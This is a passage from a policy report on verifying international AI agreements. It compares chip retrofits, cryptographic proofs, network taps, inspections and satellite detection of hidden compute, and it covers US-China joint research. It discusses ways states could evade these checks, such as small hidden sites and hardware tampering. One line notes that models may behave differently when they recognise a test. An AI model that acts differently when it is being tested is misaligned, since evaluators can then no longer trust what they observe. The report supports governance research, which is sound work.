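The first and last rows come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who use the contrast to argue for cryptography. The comparison favors their proposal because the 36-month estimate is for a deployable prototype, while the six-to-ten-year estimate is for installing chips across whole clusters. Ansari takes the third row from an earlier study. It adds up to between five and a half and eight years, which roughly agrees with the other forecast for chips. The second row is Harack and colleagues' 2025 forecast for a combination of techniques.

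The 36-month system could use either a physical network tap owned by the verifier or a network card in the prover's cluster that signs a statement about the traffic it has handled. The card could enter service sooner, but it is more vulnerable to tampered firmware and corrupted suppliers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that any system facing well-resourced adversaries needs the tap. A prototype in mid-2029 might therefore be suitable for a regulator and a cooperative company well before it is suitable for two rival states.

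Cankaya's draft sets a target of installing retrofitted equipment within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The timeframe excludes the work of finishing the design and testing it against attacks.

Ansari argues that governing AI through hardware is practical only while a few companies make the chips, and that this period may be over by the time the research is finished. Today, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

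### Where the research agendas agree

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, six short-notice inspections, and six satellite surveillance. Only four call for cryptographic proof of training, and three for rerunning declared workloads. The proposals thus rely more on inspections, chip registers and satellites than on the techniques that have attracted the most ingenious research.

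Koopmanschap and Barten explain that once every chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can always cut the power to chips whose use they cannot verify. Proofs and reruns then keep permitted work going and make the agreement easier to accept. This argument is convincing for a treaty that halts large training runs, but less so for one that leaves AI in everyday use, because a state is unlikely to agree to switch off chips that its hospitals and banks depend on whenever a check is inconclusive.

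They also find that the proposals give less attention to hidden chips than to monitored ones. Satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed in the opening example, a site with 10,000 chips, near the limit of reliable detection, could reach the ceiling of 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

Records of sales and ownership help, but they leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, leaving about 4.5 million without an identified owner. An intelligence agency should do better, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that public sources could confirm.

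Some useful steps need no research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper that examines more than 20 options for how states could verify limits on AI research, from international search warrants to automated reviews of training code. Whistleblower protection stands out among these options as easy to introduce.

### Retrofit or new chips, cryptography or guards

In a draft, Cankaya urges researchers to give very low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. One reason is a published attack in which the manufacturer alters the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors. The change adds no components and is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Ansari is more hopeful about chips. In the short term, regulators could adapt the performance counters already in NVIDIA's H100, although these are weak against an adversary. Later, a separate processor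 in a sealed enclosure could monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip.

Ansari and Cankaya disagree partly because they set different standards. Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence, as with IAEA seals. Cankaya doesn't expect any seal to give full assurance against the most capable states in the near future, so the draft adds guards and cameras. On these timelines, retrofitting is the only realistic choice for an agreement within about five years. New chips still deserve funding, because taps outside a server cannot monitor work that stays inside it.

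The cryptographic and physical-access approaches overlap because both need physical security. Cankaya's draft proposes starting with a guarded room and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with the proofs, but they also need a trustworthy device on the prover's cables, which somebody has to guard. Better proofs could eliminate the room that holds the prover's secrets, a large gain for the prover, but inspectors would still be needed on site.

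### Can rivals develop the tools together?

Rival countries have a strong reason to design verification devices jointly, because a device designed by one will look like a spying device to the other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a back door in shared equipment. They conclude that verification and shared protocols may nevertheless be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. As a precedent, they cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

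Some parts of AI verification are much safer to share than others. A format for hashing packets or a protocol for random sampling would barely help a rival build a better model. Fast training software would help, and so would a joint test of weapons knowledge. Red-teaming is the hardest case because a flaw found in one H100 server during a joint exercise is also a way into every other H100 server, so each side would be tempted to withhold its best attacks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that published work on verification could guide evaders.

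On 24 November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers addressed joint work on verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation between the two countries and consider how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. They divide verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspections, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps, respectively, seem to be natural examples. The researchers also discuss how to pursue research and development that both sides can trust. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry. The paper is meant to support dialogue and commits neither government to anything.

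Participants in the Berkeley workshop now seem to have been too pessimistic in thinking that a Chinese research community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written at Tsinghua University, Dong (2026) argues that, contrary to the usual advice, cooperation should come before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require before release. Checks would have to be continuous, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

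Dong also distrusts American safety standards and argues that they double as industrial policy, protecting certain companies and justifying export controls. Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, while Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider can check. If Dong is right, China would not accept even a technically perfect test written only by Americans.

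*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), from the same Tsinghua centre, makes the more modest proposal of a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and start with evaluation methods, pre-release testing and incident reporting. The group would not inspect data centres, but its engineers could later work on taps and proofs. IFP likewise recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop technical capacity for verification together. Xiao sees the shrinking opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet as a practical obstacle, and suggests meeting online or in third countries. Researchers also need to know that attending will not make it harder for them to travel later.
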